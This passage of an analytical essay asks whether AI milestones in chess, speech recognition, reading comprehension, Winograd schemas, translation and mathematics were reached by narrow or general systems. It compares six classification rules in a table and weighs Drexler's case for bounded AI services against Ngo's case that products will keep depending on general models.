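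The finished-product rule classifies a system by what the user runs, and the pretraining-needed rule by what developers had to build first. The base-model rule is the hardest for general AI to satisfy, because a base model may contain the knowledge a task requires but not respond in the required way. The larger-share rule treats a share of 51% the same as one of 99%. Fractional credit preserves that difference, but the result depends on every convention in the Shapley calculation. With three categories, a judge doesn't have to classify tuned models as narrow or general, but someone still has to decide what a long list of adapted systems implies.

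### Six tasks

For chess, the bar is beating the world champion. Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* quotes Douglas Hofstadter's 1979 speculation that programs able to beat anyone would not be exclusively chess programs but "programs of general intelligence", which might prefer to talk about poetry. Deep Blue proved this wrong in 1997, and the strongest chess engines today still play only chess.

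The engineer John Pierce argued in 1969 that a machine able to type whatever people said would need intelligence and a knowledge of English comparable to a native speaker's. In 2016, Microsoft researchers reported a system that got about 6% of words wrong when transcribing recorded telephone conversations, roughly the same as professional transcribers. They trained it on transcribed speech and on text chosen for the job. By 2025, several of the most accurate English systems joined an audio network to a pretrained language model, so the table assumes the best current system does too.

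Mallery and the Jargon File both called natural language understanding AI-complete. SQuAD tests a small part of that ability, because every answer is a stretch of text from the given passage. BERT, fine-tuned on SQuAD's questions, exceeded the human score on both of the test's measures in October 2018.

RoBERTa reached the threshold for Winograd schemas, about 90% on the original test, in 2019 after fine-tuning on WinoGrande. For translation, the first success was Facebook's 2019 English-to-German system, which was judged on news sentences. The best current translation systems are held to a higher standard, with professionals judging whole documents, and general models such as Google's Gemini have the strongest results under that standard.

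The mathematical entry is the planar unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs among *n* points in a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that this number grows no faster than n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture by constructing, for infinitely many values of *n*, arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. Outside mathematicians checked the model's proof, which used algebraic number theory, a field that specialists in this kind of geometry had not expected to matter.

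The table uses the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis as its entry for the best current system in mathematics. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a letter in which the mathematician Levent Alpöge describes working on the proof with Anthropic's model Claude.

### The counts

A question mark means that the label rests on judgement rather than on a direct test or a description of the system.

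| Task and system | Finished product | Pretraining needed | Base model alone | Larger share | Pretraining's fraction | Three categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, first: Deep Blue | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow | 0 | Narrow |
| Chess, now: chess engines | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow | 0 | Narrow |
| Speech, first: Microsoft, 2016 | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow | 0 | Narrow |
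| Speech, now: audio network with language model | Narrow? | Narrow | Narrow? | Narrow? | 0? | Adapted? |
| Reading, first: BERT, 2018 | Narrow | General? | Narrow | Narrow? | 0.2? | Adapted |
| Reading, now: chat model | General? | General? | General? | General? | 0.75? | General? |
| Winograd, first: RoBERTa, 2019 | Narrow | General? | Narrow | General? | 0.8? | Adapted |
| Winograd, now: chat model | General? | General? | General? | General? | 0.75? | General? |
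| Translation, first: Facebook, 2019 | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow | 0 | Narrow |
| Translation, now: Gemini | General | General? | Narrow? | General? | 0.75? | General |
| Mathematics, first: OpenAI, May 2026 | General | General? | Narrow? | Tie? | 0.5? | General? |
| Mathematics, now: Claude with Alpöge | General? | General? | Narrow? | Tie? | 0.5? | General? |
| **Total, first system** | 5 narrow, 1 general | 3 narrow, 3 general | 6 narrow | 4 narrow, 1 general, 1 tie | 1.5 of 6 | 3 narrow, 2 adapted, 1 general |
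| **Total, best system now** | 2 narrow, 4 general | 2 narrow, 4 general | 4 narrow, 2 general | 2 narrow, 3 general, 1 tie | 2.75 of 6 | 1 narrow, 1 adapted, 4 general |

The 0.8 for Winograd schemas is pretraining's share for RoBERTa under ordinary scoring. The 0.2 for reading is calculated from T5's scores on SQuAD, because no one has published all four scores for BERT. This calculation assumes that the base model would have scored zero.

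No developer has published the scores needed for the chat models. Suppose that their later training would achieve nothing on a network with random weights, and that the base model alone achieves a fraction *p* of the finished model's gain. Then

pretraining's fraction = ½ (p + 1),

which runs from 0.5, when the base model is no better than an untrained one, to 1, when it matches the finished model. The table uses the midpoint, 0.75. That is probably too low for reading and Winograd schemas, where the base model might pass by itself. Across the full range, the fractional total for current systems could be anywhere from 2 to 3.5.

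Mathematics comes out as a tie. A proof either works or it doesn't, so if the base model would never have found it, *p* is zero and each stage gets exactly half the credit. A single success by the base model, in any number of attempts, would break the tie in favour of pretraining.

Chess is narrow in every cell, and speech recognition is never general. Translation ranges from narrow under every rule to general under all but one, depending on the system. For reading and Winograd schemas, the label changes with the rule even when the system stays the same. The larger-share rule also separates these two tasks, because untuned RoBERTa could already resolve many of the pronouns, while BERT had no way to answer SQuAD questions before tuning.

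The first-system counts are better founded. Only 11 of their 36 labels rest on judgement, compared with 27 of 36 for current systems, mostly because companies publish so little about how they train their leading models. The first systems are therefore the better choice for a count that other people can check, though they are less informative about current technology.

### How the list affects the total

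The choice of tasks can matter as much as the choice of rule. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, a 2021 debate with Yudkowsky about how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe, AI safety researcher Richard Ngo opened with a version of the narrow reading. He observed that AI had solved several "grand challenges" with far less generality than people had expected, and listed chess, Go, the video games StarCraft and DOTA, and protein folding. Developers built a separate system for each of these, so all five count as narrow under every rule.

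Adding the four missing tasks to the table would change the pretraining-needed count for first systems from 3 narrow and 3 general to 7 narrow and 3 general. Removing chess and speech recognition instead, because the list is meant to cover language and reasoning, would make it 1 narrow and 3 general. Someone could honestly choose either list, but one made mostly of tasks like games and protein folding will favour narrow AI, because such tasks have plentiful data or a clear score to train against and don't require a system to understand text on every subject.

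A judge also has to decide whose opinion puts a task on the list. Hofstadter published his forecast about chess, but Davis recalls, with a warning about hindsight, that it seemed far-fetched even in 1979. Pierce's claim about speech was explicit. The unit distance problem has only less direct support, such as Chow's use of original mathematics as an example of work that requires intelligence.

The evidence is mixed on whether the Riemann hypothesis should count as AI-complete. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, told Ngo in 2021 that he was "pretty fine" with an AI proving it before the world ends. He said designing nanomachinery was a different order of problem. According to Mowshowitz, after the proof in 2026 Yudkowsky called it the result that people had most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerous AI. The two statements are compatible,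 since success at a task can be a warning sign of more general abilities without requiring them, but the 2021 statement counts against calling the problem AI-complete. A week before the proof, forecasters still expected it around 2035. That shows how hard they thought the problem was, but a very hard problem could still have a narrow solution.

Lists drawn up afterwards have a further bias. Once a machine does something, many people stop regarding it as a sign of intelligence, a tendency known as the AI effect. They may then leave out narrow systems' old successes because those tasks no longer seem to belong on the list.

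The label can also depend on when a task counts as done. In January 2018, systems from Alibaba and Microsoft narrowly passed the human score on SQuAD's exact-match measure, but not on the measure that gives partial credit. Those networks had learned most of what they did from SQuAD itself, although they used word representations derived from ordinary text. If exact match is the standard, the first system to succeed at reading was close to narrow. If translation counts as done only at professional quality on whole documents, the first system to succeed was general, and the finished-product count changes from 5–1 to 4–2.

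Speech recognition is less sensitive to the choice of rule. In 2017, IBM researchers measured a lower human error rate of 5.1%, which put Microsoft's original claim in doubt. Microsoft matched the new figure within months using another specialised system, so the stricter threshold moves the date by a year without changing the label.

Some tasks have no agreed standard for passing. Ngo thought that AIs might pass many versions of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation, while still far from general intelligence. Yudkowsky accepted this only for restricted versions. Ngo then suggested quantifying the test, and any count that includes it would need to do the same.

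Counting related benchmarks separately can also inflate a total. The timeline by Kocijan and colleagues includes WNLI, a test made from Winograd schemas that joined the GLUE collection in 2018. Systems based on BERT did no better on it than always giving the most common answer. RoBERTa reached 89.0% in June 2019, five months before its success on the original schemas. Counting WNLI, the original test and WinoGrande as three tasks would raise the number of adapted systems from two to four and make "adapted" the largest category for first systems. But the three tests measure nearly the same skill, and versions of the same model did well on all of them.

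The same problem affects current systems. One chat model could fill the reading, Winograd and translation rows, so those three successes for general AI are not independent evidence. In mathematics, OpenAI tested its model on a collection of Erdős's problems, and counting every solved problem separately could make 2026 outweigh all earlier years. Alpöge and Claude's method also proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, but counting that as a second success would be hard to justify.

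### Results from 2025 and 2026

Many of the best-known AI results of 2025 and 2026 came from pretrained models with a great deal of later training, including reinforcement learning. Whether these models are classified as narrow or general under a given rule depends on whether that training counts as part of making a general model or as tuning for a task.

OpenAI and Anthropic describe the models behind several mathematical results as general-purpose. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer and harder tasks* reports that an experimental OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI described it as a general-purpose reasoning model that drew on advances in reinforcement learning and had no specific training on Olympiad tasks. It also described the unit distance model as general-purpose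 rather than trained specifically for mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* credits a "general-purpose internal research model" with translating the theorem's proof into a form that a computer can check.

"General-purpose" describes what a model is for. A general-purpose model could still have been trained on millions of mathematics problems, alongside programming and much else. OpenAI's statement about the unit distance result rules out a system trained specifically for mathematics, but it doesn't rule out a large amount of mathematics in the later training.

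If a judge treats reinforcement learning on mathematics as tuning for the task, mathematics moves from general to adapted in the three-category count of current systems, and the totals become 1 narrow, 2 adapted and 3 general. If the judge treats all training after pretraining as adaptation, including the training that makes a chat model follow instructions, the totals become 1 narrow, 5 adapted and 0 general. This second rule is hard to defend, because a model that follows instructions can do more kinds of task than its base model. The first rule is more reasonable, but applying it requires information that companies rarely publish.

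The finished-product rule is also hard to apply. To formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic ran a team of agents for almost two weeks with a tool called Prove2Me, which kept a plan of intermediate theorems. The model was general, but the whole system had one purpose. For the Riemann hypothesis, the system included a person, Alpöge, who wrote that he had guided the work to the right starting point and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. None of the six rules accounts for a mathematician's share of the credit.

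The most defensible label for these results is "general", which describes the models' range even if the results depended on specialised training. Ngo predicted in 2021 that AIs well short of general intelligence would keep mastering new tasks until after AIs were superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many kinds of research. He may have been right that AIs would reach that level before AGI, depending on how AGI is defined. But the systems that proved the theorems look much less like Deep Blue than his examples suggested.

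### Two claims that people draw from the count

People use counts like these to support two claims about narrow AI. The first is that a narrow product is enough for the task, and the second is that nobody needs to build a general model to make that product. The finished-product rule tests the first claim, and the pretraining-needed rule tests the second.

In five of the six tasks, the first system to succeed was a narrow product, but only three of those products did not need broad pretraining. The two that needed it were for reading comprehension and Winograd schemas. Fine-tuned BERT is a narrow product that answers questions about a passage, so it supports the claim that narrow products are enough. It also counts against the claim that narrow AI can do without broad models, because networks trained from scratch on the same questions did far worse.

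Both are claims about what is possible, so one good example establishes either one for a task. A better general system built later, such as Gemini in translation, does not refute the example. For the same reason, the lack of a narrow success in mathematics is weak evidence that none is possible, particularly if few people are still trying to build one.

The word "general" also covers a wide range of base models, from BERT to those behind the leading chat models. If the worry is about powerful AI with many abilities, a task that needs only a BERT-sized base is nearly as reassuring as one that needs no pretraining. A product that needs a leading chat model is less reassuring, even if its use is just as narrow. A count for safety purposes should therefore record how capable a base model each task required, which none of the six rules does.

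### Drexler's case for bounded products

Eric Drexler's argument in *Reframing superintelligence* mainly concerns products. He distinguishes two ways of limiting an AI system. A developer can restrict its knowledge, or can train it for one task without restricting its knowledge. He uses translation to show why the second may be needed. Like Bar-Hillel, he thought that translating any text as well as a person would require wide knowledge of the world, so developers will have good reason to add more. Yet the finished system still takes in one string of text and returns another. Drexler concludes that a system can have broad knowledge and still perform a stable, limited task, and he expects the same of systems that drive cars or plan a city's transport.

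Drexler used Google's translation research as evidence. One network with 278 million parameters handled 12 language pairs almost as well as the best networks trained on a single pair. It represented sentences with the same meaning similarly across languages, which suggests that it had learned something about meaning independent of any one language. Drexler also expected the parts of a larger system to share knowledge freely. A component that translated chemistry textbooks would benefit from what others had learned from mathematics texts, so developers would divide up knowledge for efficiency, not to restrict what any component could learn.

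Drexler's main example in 2019, Google's networks, supported both claims about narrow AI because the networks were narrow products without broad pretraining. Large language models separated the two claims, as Drexler acknowledged in a 2023 update, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*. He wrote that he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but that one general technology now provided translation, summaries, medical answers and computer code. He concluded that "generality facilitates specialization". Developers still adapt these models to particular tasks, which makes them cheaper, better and more reliable at those tasks.

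That keeps the claim about products but largely gives up the claim that nobody needs a general model to make them. Drexler also conceded that language models had significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument that a single general agent would be more complex than a collection of services. He wrote that general systems able to act on their own might be easier to build than he had thought, and that somebody would probably build them.

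### The case that products will keep depending on general models

Ngo argued for the opposing view before most of this evidence existed. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he points out that people use most of the same mental faculties for nearly everything they do. If many AI services need similar faculties, it would probably be more efficient to build them once, in a single system that could also learn new tasks quickly without retraining. Ngo thought that such a system would no longer be a service in Drexler's sense, and would instead be the kind of AGI that people were already worried about.

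Ngo also doubted that developers could divide complex work among services with clearly defined jobs. To write his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and keep revising it. He could not see how one service would hold that impression and pass it to another that wrote essays. Systems that learn their own internal divisions already tended to beat systems with parts designed by people. Ngo summed up the difficulty as a dilemma in which powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

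The record since then supports the part about shared faculties. BERT, RoBERTa and the medical and translation models of the 2020s all reused a base trained once on broad text. Medical models also tended to fall behind as their bases aged, so a company may need a new general model every year or two to keep a specialised product competitive.

Drexler's best reply is to distinguish a general model from a general agent. A base model can hold a vast amount of knowledge without pursuing any goal, and its developers can turn it into products that each do a limited job. In his EA Global talk, *Reframing superintelligence*, he had already argued that developers would use each advance in general learning to offer a wider range of services. On this view, translation products' dependence on general models is neither surprising nor a great problem. Distillation could also weaken that dependence, because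 the distilled model can run without the large one.

Ngo's side replies that the general model still exists outside the distilled product, and that anyone who obtains the general model's weights can build something other than a translator. Drexler concedes much of this. He wrote in 2023 that language models could readily attempt to act out the worst kinds of agent behaviour, and he expected people who misuse AI to be the main threat.

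Ngo accepted that specialised services might replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before any single system could do everything. His example was a model that learned from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them, without understanding law as they do. Such an outcome would almost completely satisfy the claim about products.

Drexler and Ngo therefore disagree less about fine-tuned specialists than their general positions suggest. Drexler seems right that a product can contain a great deal of knowledge and still do one job, at least while its interface and users keep it to that job. Ngo also seems right that developers would find it wasteful to build the same abilities separately for every task. They still disagree about how dangerous a general model is before anyone turns it into an agent, and about whether developers who have one will be content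 to sell translation systems. A count of AI-complete tasks has very little bearing on either question.
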